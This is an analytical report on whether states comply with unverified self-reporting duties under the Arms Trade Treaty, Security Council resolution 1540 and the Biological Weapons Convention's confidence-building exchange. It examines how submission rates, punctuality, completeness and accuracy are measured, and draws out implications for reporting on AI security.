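# Compliance with unverified self-reporting duties in international security regimes, and what it implies for AI security

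## What an unverified reporting duty is and how compliance is measured

A self-reporting duty is a requirement or formal request that a state or company describe its own conduct to an outside body. Arms control and export control rely heavily on these duties. Governments report on the weapons they have sold, the laboratories they run, and the laws they have passed to keep dangerous materials from smugglers. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, inspectors visit and compare part of what a state has declared with what they find. In many other regimes the duty is unverified, meaning that no body has the power to inspect or otherwise test what a state has written.

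When states must report on themselves and nobody can check what they say, do they report, and are their reports true? The answer now also matters for AI, because a government or international body that wanted to know how well AI developers protect their systems from theft and sabotage might well start by asking them for a report.

There is less research on compliance with self-reporting duties than one would expect. Karlas, in *Self-Reporting Compliance in International Institutions*, describes self-reporting as the most widespread monitoring tool in international institutions. He studies 39 treaties from 2000 to 2015 and finds that compliance differs greatly between states and between institutions. Creamer and Simmons begin *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* by acknowledging that scholars know almost nothing about whether or how self-reporting works. Compliance is hard to study partly because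 "compliance" with a reporting duty can mean several things, and the figures can differ greatly depending on which meaning is used.

### Binding duties, political commitments and requests

Reporting duties come in three legal grades. The strongest is a binding duty, usually created by a treaty article under which each party "shall" submit a report by some date. A party that fails to do so breaks international law. The UN Security Council can also create a binding duty without a separate treaty, since its decisions bind every UN member.

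According to the European Institute of Peace, binding paragraphs in a Security Council resolution generally start with "decides", whereas "urges", "invites" and "calls upon" signal something weaker. But even resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace, usually include non-binding provisions, according to Security Council Report's *October 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013). It cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1971 that a reader must weigh the resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and the general circumstances. On that test, the verb is good evidence but not conclusive, and a paragraph that "calls upon" states to act may sometimes bind them.

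A politically binding commitment is weaker than a legally binding one. For example, the parties to a treaty may agree at a review conference, held every few years, to exchange information that the treaty does not require. A government that then does not share the information has broken its promise, and others may criticise it, but ordinarily it has broken no law. Fife (2026) presented the closest thing to an official definition, which is still provisional, in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, on behalf of a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. It defines a non-legally binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. Lawyers have to judge each text separately, because its title does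 not settle whether it is binding. Even a clause stating that the text is not binding is only "normally sufficient", because other provisions may contradict it.

The International Law Commission wrote in a 2014 draft that the legal effect of a review conference's decision depends primarily on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. The Commission (2018) added that the parties' agreement on what a treaty means can guide its interpretation even if that agreement is not binding. A reporting form adopted at a conference could therefore affect how a court reads a vague treaty article, if the form reflects the parties' agreement on what the article means.

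The weakest grade is a request, in which a body "calls upon" or "invites" states to report. Requests are often added to existing political commitments. For example, the UN General Assembly has called upon the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to take part in an information exchange they had already agreed to at their review conferences.

Failing to submit a report required by a treaty is a breach. If reports are only requested, the "submission rate" measures how many states choose to report, and a low rate does not prove wrongdoing. There is little evidence that even binding duties produce punctual reports. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, makes annual reports compulsory. Yet the Stimson Center's *ATT Reporting Compliance at a Glance* (2024) puts on-time reporting at or below 50 per cent in each of the treaty's first eight reporting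 years.

"Universal" is also ambiguous, because it can mean all 193 members of the United Nations or just the parties to one treaty. By the Stimson Center's count, 91 of the 113 states that owed an initial report under the Arms Trade Treaty had submitted one as of March 2024. That is 81 per cent of the states that owed a report, but 47 per cent of the UN's membership. A duty on all UN members also covers governments that never volunteered for it, unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that chose to join.

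### Submission, punctuality, completeness and accuracy

Four measures distinguish the different meanings of compliance. The submission rate is the number of reports received divided by the number due, as of a stated date. The on-time rate is the number received by the deadline divided by the number due. Completeness is how much of the requested information a report contains, and in what detail. Accuracy is whether that information is true.

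Submission is hard to measure when a state has nothing to declare. Such a state should send a nil report, a form stating that nothing happened in the period, but the Stimson Center suspects that some governments with no arms transfers send nothing. Outsiders can't tell these governments apart from those that neglected to report or are concealing transfers. Other governments ticked the box for a nil report and then listed transfers.

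The measured rate of punctuality depends a good deal on the denominator. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, collected every report that governments had sent to the committee overseeing the UN Convention against Torture. Between 1988 and January 2012 the committee received 313 of the 506 reports due (62 per cent). Only 19 came on time, which is 6 per cent of the reports received (the figure Creamer and Simmons give) but under 4 per cent of those due. Another 107 arrived within the year, bringing the total to a quarter of those due, and 65 were more than five years late. Compliance can also be measured by state. In June 2011, 122 of the convention's 147 parties (83 per cent) had at least one periodic report overdue, although that figure includes some to which the committee had granted a later date.

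Measuring completeness requires someone to read and grade the reports. Creamer and Simmons scored each report on how openly it recognised shortcomings and how well it answered the committee's earlier observations. A report's length is a poor substitute for this grading. One complaint in the literature they review is that governments, including the United States, fill their reports with long extracts from legislation and say little about actual practice.

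Creamer and Simmons say that their score does not measure accuracy, and no score based only on a report's text could. A government may report no failings because it has none or because it hides them, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. Checking accuracy requires evidence about the government's conduct from someone else, such as a trading partner's figures or a journalist's investigation. Governments do occasionally correct their own reports. The Stimson Center found that at least three parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had updated their annual reports in eight years, in one case by handwriting corrections on the form. The number may be small because the first versions are careful or because nobody goes back to them.

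Whether the public can read a report also matters. Only the regime's secretariat and other member states can read a private report, so journalists, campaigners and academics cannot use it, but it still counts in full towards the submission rate. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) describes a consistent trend towards private reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty and argues that this makes state behaviour in the arms trade harder to understand. Privacy also weakens accuracy indirectly, because outsiders cannot contradict a report they have not read. If Creamer and Simmons are right that self-reporting works largely by giving domestic groups information they can use to press their own government, a private report removes most of that pressure.

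### One regime, five honest figures

Suppose a hypothetical regime has 100 member states, and each owes one report. Forty states report on time, 65 have reported by the end of the year, and 80 have reported after five years. Of those 80 reports, 25 are private and 20 are detailed enough to be useful.

| What counts as compliance | States | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the deadline | 40 of 100 | 40% |
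| Reported by the end of the year | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| Reported within five years | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Reported within five years, in public | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Reported within five years, in detail | 20 of 100 | 20% |

Compliance can accurately be given as 80, 65, 55, 40 or 20 per cent, depending on the measure, so an official defending the regime can cite 80 and a critic can cite 20. The totals also don't show how the measures overlap. If the 20 detailed reports are all private, none of the 55 public reports is detailed enough to be useful.

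The table has no row for accuracy because the example includes no information about it. Anywhere from zero to 80 of the reports could be truthful.

Disputes over compliance with the Arms Trade Treaty turn partly on how it is measured. The Heritage Foundation's *The Failure of Conventional Arms Reporting Under the Arms Trade Treaty*, written by a critic of the treaty who was attending its fourth conference, reported that only 47 of 97 parties (48 per cent) had submitted both an initial report and a current annual report. For June 2018, about two months before that conference, the Stimson Center puts the rate for initial reports alone at 73 per cent. The Heritage figure is lower partly because it requires two reports instead of one and divides by all parties, whereas the Stimson Center divides only by those whose report was already due. Both methods are legitimate, but a reader who saw only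 one figure would get a quite different idea of how well the treaty was working.

### Why the newest year looks worst

Late reports also distort comparisons over time. Suppose the 100 invented states behave the same way every year: 40 report on time, 65 have reported by the end of the year, and 80 have reported after five years. An observer who counts just after this year's deadline will find 80 of the reports due five years ago, somewhat more than 65 of those due last year, and 40 of those due this year. A graph of these counts would slope downwards and suggest that compliance is falling, though the states' behaviour has not changed. In five years, this year's count will also have reached 80, and a newer year will have the lowest count.

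The Arms Trade Treaty's annual reports show this pattern, possibly with some real decline mixed in. By the Stimson Center's count, parties had submitted 87 per cent of the reports due for 2015 and 63 per cent of those due for 2022 by 13 March 2024. Governments had had more than seven years to submit the older reports and less than one year to submit the newer ones, so the 24-point drop is not a fair measure of decline. On-time rates are easier to compare because the same test applies to every year's reports. They fell from 49 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2022, the lowest on record, but unevenly, with a peak of 50 per cent for 2018. Between the first four years and the last four, the average on-time rate fell by about five points and the average overall rate by ten or eleven. The on-time figures modestly support the Stimson Center's description of decreasing rates of compliance. In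 2024, nobody could tell how much of the remaining gap would close as late reports came in.

When states owe a report only once, the compliance rate can mislead in the opposite direction. The backlog shrinks as late reports come in, so the rate tends to rise even if governments are no more diligent than before. Under the same treaty, the rate for initial reports rose from 72 per cent in May 2017 to 81 per cent in March 2024, while the rate for annual reports declined.

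Submission rates should be compared over the same length of time, for instance by counting only reports that arrive within twelve months of each deadline. Otherwise, a submission rate should at least include the date of the count.

### What the reports are for

Which measure of compliance matters most depends on what the report is for. Wilton Park names trust, learning and accountability as purposes of reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty, and wants reports to lead to better-informed assistance. Across security regimes, reports are commonly meant to reassure other states, find gaps in national controls, match aid to need, and set a baseline that would make a later breach visible.

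How much reports reassure other governments depends on how regularly they arrive. A government that reads its neighbour's report every spring will notice if one year it doesn't come, so an unbroken record of punctual reports is informative in itself. The average submission rate across all members is much less useful, because 80 reports out of 100 offer little reassurance if the missing 20 include the state with the largest arsenal.

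When reports are used to find gaps, punctuality hardly matters, because laws and licensing offices change slowly and a report that comes a year late will still be mostly correct. The reports need to be complete and, above all, candid. A government that copies out its statutes and admits no weakness has not identified anything that anyone could fix, even if it reports on time.

Matching aid to need also requires complete reporting, but only from the states that need aid, and those may be the ones that do not report. Of the 22 states whose initial reports under the Arms Trade Treaty were overdue in March 2024, the Stimson Center classed nine as least developed countries and ten as small island developing states. A donor should therefore look at the submission rate among poor and small states and can largely ignore the global rate. Withholding a report from the public does little harm here,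 because other member states can still read it.

Providing a baseline is the hardest purpose for an unverified regime to serve. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* describes the main goal of verification as determining whether states comply, and thereby promoting compliance. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists detecting and deterring breaches among verification's objectives. A report that nobody can test will not expose a breach by itself, but it does commit a government to a statement. If a state declares four laboratories and a defector later describes a fifth, the declaration becomes evidence against the state, provided it was specific enough to contradict. Accuracy is ultimately the most important measure, but detail also matters because other governments can confront a state with a specific claim that turns out to be false, which a vague report, even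 a truthful one, does not allow.

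## Security Council resolution 1540: reports on controls over weapons materials and exports

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had reported to the Security Council at least once on how they keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. That is 96 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty's one-off reports in 2024. But the 96 per cent figure counts a government that reported once in 2004 the same as one that has updated its report ever since, and a five-line report the same as a 61-page one.

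The reports originate in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Two months earlier, A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology. The existing weapons treaties differed in membership and rules, which left gaps that a network like his could use. The United States led the effort to close these gaps with a single decision that would bind every UN member.

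### What the Council decided and what it called for

The first three paragraphs of the resolution contain the main duties. States may not help "non-State actors", meaning people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority, to obtain or use these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to make, acquire, transport or use the weapons, or to finance attempts to do so. They must also account for and guard weapons materials, police their borders, and regulate exports, transit and the related financing and transport, with penalties for violations.

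The Council required laws and controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" but hardly explained either word. Pakistan's ambassador complained at the UN Security Council's *5097th meeting* (2004) that there were no agreed international standards in the areas where the Council would be examining states. Olberg (2006), in *Implementing Resolution 1540*, criticised the term "related materials", which is vaguer than the detailed lists that groups of exporting states had already drawn up. Two governments with identical laws could therefore report in good faith and still reach opposite conclusions about whether they comply.

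Each of these three paragraphs opens with the binding verb "Decides". In paragraph 4, on reporting, the Council "decides" to establish a committee "and to this end calls upon States to present a first report" within six months, by 28 October 2004. The binding verb therefore covers the committee but not the reports. The drafters could have written that "all States shall" report, the binding formula they used in each of the first three paragraphs.

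According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, the Council repeated its call for first reports in resolutions of 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022. Each time, it made a request when it could have issued an order. The guidelines leave the format and contents of a report to each state.

Many people nevertheless describe the reports as mandatory. The committee's first chair, Mihnea Motoc of Romania, told the UN Security Council in December 2004 that all states "have to present" a report, and he sent governments two notes reminding them of their "reporting obligations". Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes all UN members as "obliged" to report. The synopsis of *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (Weiner, Braun and colleagues, 2007) states both that the resolution "obligated" states to report and that the committee relies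 on "voluntary self-reporting". A statement at the Council's 7169th meeting, in 2014, called reporting voluntary.

Motoc's language is probably the best evidence that reporting is mandatory, since the circumstances count as well as the verb. But it does not outweigh the text, which uses one verb to require controls and another to request a report. Anyone drafting a similar resolution for AI security would also have to choose between those verbs. On this reading, a state that has never reported has not broken international law, and it may even have good controls.

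### How the committee handles a report

All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on the 1540 Committee. In 2004 the committee set up three subcommittees and gave each of them a third of the world's states, in alphabetical order. It endorsed the recruitment of its first four experts only on 1 December 2004, about five weeks after the reports were due. When a report had gaps, the committee wrote back and gave the government two more months to fill them. Chile was the first to send additional information, in May 2005.

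The committee's main tool is the matrix, a grid that breaks the resolution into separate items and records which laws and measures a state has for each. Experts fill in each state's matrix mainly from its national report, though they may add official information from other sources. After the first round of reviews, each reporting state received a matrix showing what the committee had expected and what the state had covered. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* credits the matrix with helping states understand their responsibilities.

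A matrix can show whether a state's reporting is complete, but it is a poor test of accuracy because the experts rely largely on governments' accounts of themselves, even when they add official information. A statute can also fill a cell in the grid even if no customs officer has ever enforced it. Weiner and colleagues at Stanford University made a similar criticism in 2007. They thought the reports had produced detailed descriptions of laws and agencies, and they urged the committee to ask next what states were doing with those laws. They drew up a long set of questions about enforcement and summarised the answers they could find in the reports of 37 states.

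Some of their other proposals would have brought the committee closer to being an independent check. They wanted it to accept information from international organisations, campaigners, businesses and individuals, and to receive sensitive material from governments in confidence. They also wanted it to tailor its questions to the risks in each country, because they feared that sending every state the same requests would cause reporting fatigue. They asked for a long or indefinite mandate, more money, a permanent staff of independent experts, and a voluntary fund to help states pay for compliance.

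The Council has since granted part of this. The committee's mandate, originally two years, now runs to November 2032. The Council formalised a Group of Experts in 2011 and encouraged a trust fund, which pays for workshops, training and travel. But it has not given the experts independence. They have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, according to the Stimson Center, and they may not directly suggest how a particular state could best carry out the resolution.

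### From 51 reports to 185

Olberg counted 51 reports by the deadline. The UN then had 191 members, so 27 per cent reported on time. The total rose quickly over the next few months, then slowly for twenty years.

| Date of count | States that had reported | UN members | Submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 (deadline) | 51 | 191 | 27% |
| 5 December 2004 | 86 | 191 | 45% |
| 1 June 2005 | 119 | 191 | 62% |
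| 30 May 2006 | 129 | 191 | 68% |
| 17 August 2007 | 136 | 192 | 71% |
| 2014 | 172 | 193 | 89% |
| August 2025 | 185 | 193 | 96% |
| March 2026 | 185 | 193 | 96% |

(Motoc gave the figure of 86 for 5 December, and Olberg gives the same figure for January 2005. The European Union also sent a report, which the table leaves out.)

Of the 134 states that reported late, 68 did so within about seven months of the deadline, and the other 66 took up to two decades. Weiner and colleagues noted that only seven more states reported between May 2006 and August 2007, although the Council and the committee were pressing hard for reports. Another 36 had reported by 2014, and 13 more by 2025.

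Olberg considered the early response rather high by the standards of other UN bodies, especially with only six months' notice, and that seems fair. By June 2005, a request had produced the same submission rate as the binding duty to report under the Convention against Torture. However, the comparison favours resolution 1540, because states must submit a new report every few years under the torture convention, while a single report under resolution 1540 counts permanently.

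Updates are much rarer. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), two states had sent additional information since the previous briefing in March 2024. That is two of the 185 reporting states in a little over sixteen months. By then the committee had received 539 reports since 2004. Subtracting the first reports leaves 354 additions, an average of fewer than two per reporting state in 21 years. Many of these are probably old, since 87 states had answered the committee's follow-up questionnaire by August 2007.

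States that don't update their reports are not in default, because the Council only "encourages" updates, but the information goes out of date. Liberia, for example, last submitted a report in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which serves as the committee's secretariat. A report that old may describe agencies that no longer exist, and it will not mention any controls the government has added since.

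### What 48 early reports contained

Olberg read 48 of the reports that had arrived by 1 June 2005, about 40 per cent of the total. They came from 47 states and the European Union. The sample leans towards large and strategically important states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, India, Israel, Iran and Pakistan. The reports he left out may well have been thinner.

He looked mainly at what governments had done since the resolution passed, recording for each of 17 provisions whether a report named a measure taken after April 2004 or one still being planned. The 48 reports named 27 new measures and 50 planned ones. Nine in ten reports mentioned the duty to pass criminal laws and the duty to control exports, while 63 per cent mentioned the call to inform industry and the public. But only seven states reported a new measure under the paragraph on criminal laws, the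 most for any provision, and two reported one on accounting for and securing materials.

Eighteen of the 48 named no new measure. Olberg did not think this showed non-compliance, since few parliaments can draft and pass a law in six months. A committee staff member also told him that many governments did not understand what the resolution required. Other governments already had the laws. Russia's report, the most comprehensive, commented on every provision but named no new measure. The American report, the longest at 61 pages, went back as far as 1954, and its only new project was an offer of help to other countries. A report with no new measures could therefore come from a state that had put the required laws in place decades ago or from one that had not started, and Olberg's count does not distinguish between them.

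The least informative report came from Yemen, which stated in five lines that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Yemen submitted it only after Motoc sent a reminder two months past the deadline. Reports under the resolution are supposed to explain how a state stops private groups from getting such weapons. Yemen's didn't, but it still counted as a report.

The quality of a country's report was also a poor guide to its proliferation risk. Malaysia, where one of the key businesses in Khan's network had operated, did not address two of the provisions on domestic controls in its report and only vaguely promised legislation. Pakistan, Khan's own country, was among the first to report, and its comprehensive account included a new export control law. Olberg could not tell from the report whether Pakistan was enforcing that law. Iran's report was also thorough, though it named no measures taken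 since the resolution.

Britain tried to make reporting easier by turning its own report, which it started soon after the Council adopted the resolution, into a kind of model and sending it to a number of other governments. Several copied its division into "action taken" and "planned/ongoing action". A model like this surely helps a small foreign ministry that has never written such a report, and it makes reports easier to compare. But it also makes it easier to produce a report that looks complete, so a rise in submissions that is partly due to a template is weaker evidence about the state of the controls than the same rise without one.

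### Which states carry out the controls

Two statistical studies have examined which states implement the resolution. The larger is a George Mason University dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), which assembled data on every UN member from 2006 to 2015. It found that states had, on average, implemented fewer than half of the obligations the committee itemises. By 2014, 89 per cent of states had reported to the committee, which suggests that reporting was much easier than doing what the resolution requires.

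The dissertation then used regressions to find which kinds of state had implemented more of the resolution. Economic capacity, foreign aid and the activity of non-governmental organisations were all associated with higher implementation. So were population, membership of non-proliferation treaties and export control groups, and having industries or ports relevant to these weapons. Some of these factors suggest that states comply when they are able to, and others that they comply when it suits them or when someone presses them. The dissertation concludes that both explanations have support.

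The dissertation also looked separately at the states that matter most for proliferation, such as those with large stocks of dangerous materials and those whose ports handle a lot of transit trade. These states had implemented a higher share of the obligations relevant to them than the world as a whole, which the dissertation takes as a sign that the world is safer than it was in 2004. This goes further than the data allow. If the data come largely from the committee's matrices, as seems likely, they record laws and measures that governments say they have. A state that describes its laws more fully would then score better than an equally careful state that writes less, and even a real law makes the world safer only if someone enforces it.

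Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a research report for the US Air War College, tested the narrower idea that states which respect the rule of law at home will also carry out resolution 1540. He measured compliance with the 2012 and 2014 scores from an index by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. The index scores each country from 0 to 100 on resolution 1540, combining whether it has reported with how far it has implemented the resolution. He measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money that people keep in savings and similar accounts instead of in cash or demand deposits, on the theory that people tie up their money only where they trust the courts to enforce contracts.

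The rule of law made no detectable difference to the resolution 1540 score (coefficient 4.4, standard error 6.1), although it did predict a country's overall index score. Conroy found that two other factors, the competitiveness of a country's politics and its region's average score, were statistically significant.

Neither of these results should carry much weight. The coefficient for political competition is 0.297 on a scale that Conroy describes as running from 1 to 5, so moving from the most repressive category to the most open would add about 1.2 points out of 100. The regional coefficient is larger, at 1.11, but it is partly a product of the method. Conroy averaged the scores in each of six world regions and then used that average to predict the scores of the countries in it. A regression of this kind gives a coefficient of about one even if no government pays any attention to its neighbours.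 The result shows that regions differ, but not that states copy one another, as the title suggests they do, though the dissertation, which uses more years of data, also reports that implementation spreads geographically.

### What brought the reports in

The committee has sought missing reports since the beginning. After his two notes to all governments in 2004, Motoc met regional groups of states in August 2005 to ask for more reports. The Council later told the committee to offer its expertise to states that had not yet reported. By August 2025, eleven states had asked the committee directly for help with a report or with a voluntary action plan, which sets out what a government intends to do next.

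The committee also encourages each government to name a point of contact, an official who can answer its letters and coordinate the ministries that hold the information. There were 157 of these contacts by March 2026. Naming one is sensible because a report on resolution 1540 may need material from the customs service, the health ministry and the nuclear regulator. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached the contacts of 105 states and received 34 replies. Many of those who replied said they had difficulty with reporting or were unclear about their role. They were presumably among the more active contacts, so these problems may be more common among the rest. The committee's training courses for contacts stopped for four years during the pandemic and resumed in 2024.

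It is hard to say how much the committee contributed to the rise to 185. Reports came in fastest in the first months, when it had sent reminders but had hardly any staff, and some of those governments were surely just late and would have reported anyway. The best evidence that persistence helped is that 36 states reported between 2007 and 2014, long after the initial push. The Council renewed its call twice in those years and strengthened the position of the committee's experts. But this evidence rests only on timing, and the committee didn't leave any group of states alone that could serve as a comparison.

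More recently the same methods have produced very little. The committee wrote to the eight remaining states in June 2024, its chair met several of them during the year, and it wrote again in September 2025, but the number of states that had reported did not change, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The eight have received reminders for more than twenty years, so another letter is unlikely to persuade them to report. The committee also took part in 47 outreach events between January 2024 and early August 2025, and received its two updates in roughly the same period. The events have other purposes, such as training officials and matching requests for help with offers. The committee and its experts visited four states in 2025 to help with action plans.

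### Six experts and a disputed mandate

The committee relies on a small Group of Experts for this work. The group should have nine members but had six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Every proposal the experts make must pass a no-objection procedure, so any one of the fifteen governments on the committee can block it.

The United States wants the committee to supervise its experts less, while Russia insists on strict direction. Their dispute reflects a disagreement about what the reports are for. According to the UN's summary of a debate in August 2025, the Russian delegate said that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs, and that "control and oversight" were not the committee's functions. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences, including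 a forum on carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain also complained of "unwarranted objections", without naming anyone.

Russia's position has some basis in the resolution's text, which gives the committee no power to inspect and asks states to act through their own national procedures. Other governments had similar worries in 2004, when India asked who would monitor the monitors. But Russia's position means that the people who know most about a report's gaps need permission from fifteen governments before they can go and discuss them.

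The dispute has also slowed routine business. In 2025 the committee went through six revisions of its annual work programme without agreeing on any. The United States blamed China, accusing it of spreading a false story about how export controls affect trade, and China rejected the charge. Britain, the vice-chair, secured agreement on the 2026 programme with a single draft. Britain's expert, Laura Navalta, told UNODA's newsletter that the draft had deliberately avoided areas likely to cause disagreement. In March 2026 the committee had no chair because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead which committee.

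These shortages come at an awkward time, because the committee must complete a comprehensive review of how states are carrying out the resolution by December 2027. It agreed on a plan in December 2025, has begun updating the matrices, and invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Britain has said it will revise its own matrix from scratch. At the end of June 2026 the review was still in preparation, and the experts were briefing the disarmament office on their progress. The total of first reports can rise by at most eight, so the number of governments that answer the invitation will be a better measure of whether states still take reporting seriously.

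## The Biological Weapons Convention: annual confidence-building reports

The Biological Weapons Convention asks its parties for a new report every year, so its figures show whether governments keep reporting, unlike those for resolution 1540. In 2024, 113 governments submitted reports, about 60 per cent of the parties and the highest number since the exchange began in 1987. Governments that report regularly can still be dishonest. The Soviet Union took part from the first year while it was running an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

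### A ban without inspectors

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and it was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). The parties set up the unit in 2006 and pay for it. It is a UN office in Geneva with four posts. The convention has no other permanent staff, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own international organisation.

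The negotiators left out inspections for technical and political reasons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. Many Western officials also thought biological weapons had little military value, so they considered an unverifiable ban an acceptable risk. The treaty instead requires parties to consult one another about problems, and allows a party that suspects a breach to ask the Security Council to investigate, though any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

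At their second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". A group of scientific and technical experts designed the forms in 1987, and the parties submitted the first reports that year. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April.

The 1986 text states that the parties "are to implement" these measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation". This is firmer than the "calls upon" of resolution 1540, but it comes from a conference declaration, and the treaty itself does not mention the reports. Later review conferences used the weaker verbs "urge" and "call upon". The reports are usually described as politically binding, but the parties disagree about what that means. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 interview study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues,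 found substantial support for two opposite readings, including among national delegations. Some interviewees thought a political commitment was still a commitment, and pointed out that the parties had adopted the reports by consensus, just as they adopt decisions about meeting dates and annual financial contributions. Others thought the reports were voluntary because no treaty requires them. On either reading, a government that submits no report has not broken the treaty.

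### What the forms ask

The 1987 exchange covered four topics. The third review conference expanded it in 1991 to roughly its present form.

| Form | What it asks about | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cover sheet, with boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment | 1987 |
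| A, part 2 | National programmes of defence against biological weapons | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Publication of research results | 1987 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1987 (deleted in 2011) |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

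States use the forms to report things that a weapons programme might use or resemble, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, so that other governments can notice something odd. The forms include no question about whether a state has an offensive programme now.

The seventh review conference made only small changes in 2011. It deleted Form D and parts of some other forms, and revised the rest. The parties have not changed the forms since, although biology has changed a great deal. Several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed said that much dangerous research doesn't need a highest-containment laboratory, so the forms may miss it. Floor space and staff numbers have also become less informative, because researchers can now do on a small scale what once required large-scale production. Other questions are redundant, because anyone can find scientific papers in a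 public database, and news of an outbreak reaches the internet long before the following April's report.

The cover sheet lets governments submit nil reports, but the "nothing new to declare" box makes completeness harder to judge because it refers the reader back to an earlier report, which may have been short on detail. A government can meet its annual commitment by ticking that box for every form, and it then counts the same as one that describes each of its laboratories. The support unit has found that governments fill in the cover sheet in different ways, which makes the reports harder to compare.

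### Growth from a low base

The exchange has long had a reputation for poor participation, which is fair for most of its history. Shearer and colleagues note that no year before 2021 brought reports from more than half of the parties. Participation has grown, however, although people sometimes describe it as declining. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes about a decade of steady growth, with a minor peak in 2016 and a small dip in 2017. It is one of a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the convention's meetings for a network of campaigners.

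| Year | Reports | Parties | Submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2022 | About 55 a year on average | Varied | At most 50% in every year before 2021 |
| 2023 | 104 | 185 | 56% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

(The average is an estimate. It starts from the total of more than 2,300 reports that the support unit had received by August 2025 and subtracts those of the last three years. Guthrie counts 106 reports for 2023, where Shearer and colleagues count 104.)

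The 2025 figure is lower than the 2024 figure only because the year was unfinished. According to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the parties that the unit had received 102 reports by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. New members do not explain the growth, since only nine states have joined since 2017.

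Punctuality has also improved, though it is still poor. The number of governments that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, or from about 21 to 35 per cent of the parties. In 2024, 25 of the 113 reports arrived after mid-August, at least four months late.

By August 2025, 35 parties had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020. The other 154, or 81 per cent, had reported at least once. The comparable figure for resolution 1540 is 96 per cent. But only 63 parties, a third of the total, had reported every year from 2020 to 2025.

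Feakes attributed the growth largely to outreach, along with greater interest among the parties. Since 2022 his unit has held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties. These events cannot explain all of the growth, because the number of reports was already rising before 2022. The evidence that outreach helped is stronger for governments that had never reported. One sent its first report in 2020, and nine did so in the first seven and a half months of 2025. However, nobody has compared trained governments with similar untrained ones, and the unit trains governments that ask for help, which were presumably already inclined to report.

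Governments that start reporting usually continue. Shearer and colleagues calculate that of 128 states that sent a first report in 2020 or earlier, 88 (69 per cent) reported in at least half of the years that followed. Without the states that have reported consistently since the early years, the share is still 60 per cent. Helping governments with a first report therefore looks worthwhile, although those that needed a lot of persuading may be less likely to send a second.

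### What diplomats and experts think of the reports

Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied why the reports had done so little to build confidence. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. They were promised that their remarks would not be attributed. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and notes with 73 themes, and concentrated on those that came up in at least ten interviews or that delegations and independent experts raised at clearly different rates.

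Their study is the most detailed recent account of how the people involved see the system. It does not show how many reports are incomplete or false, because the researchers did not grade reports or compare them with outside evidence, and they took no position on whether the interviewees were right. Their sample also leans towards states that report regularly, which gave 17 of the 23 delegation interviews. Only two interviews were with states that rarely or never report. Its evidence about missing reports therefore comes mostly from governments that send them. Feakes told the parties that his support unit had also received little information from governments that report irregularly or never about their reasons.

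The interviewees described participation as a trade-off between effort and value. The official who compiles a report has to find out which laboratories and programmes count, then get information from several ministries and sometimes from companies. The first report is by far the hardest, and after that many delegations update the previous year's version. The benefit to other countries is less obvious, especially when many governments send nothing and few people read the reports that are submitted. Poor participation makes the exchange less valuable, which gives governments another reason not to take part.

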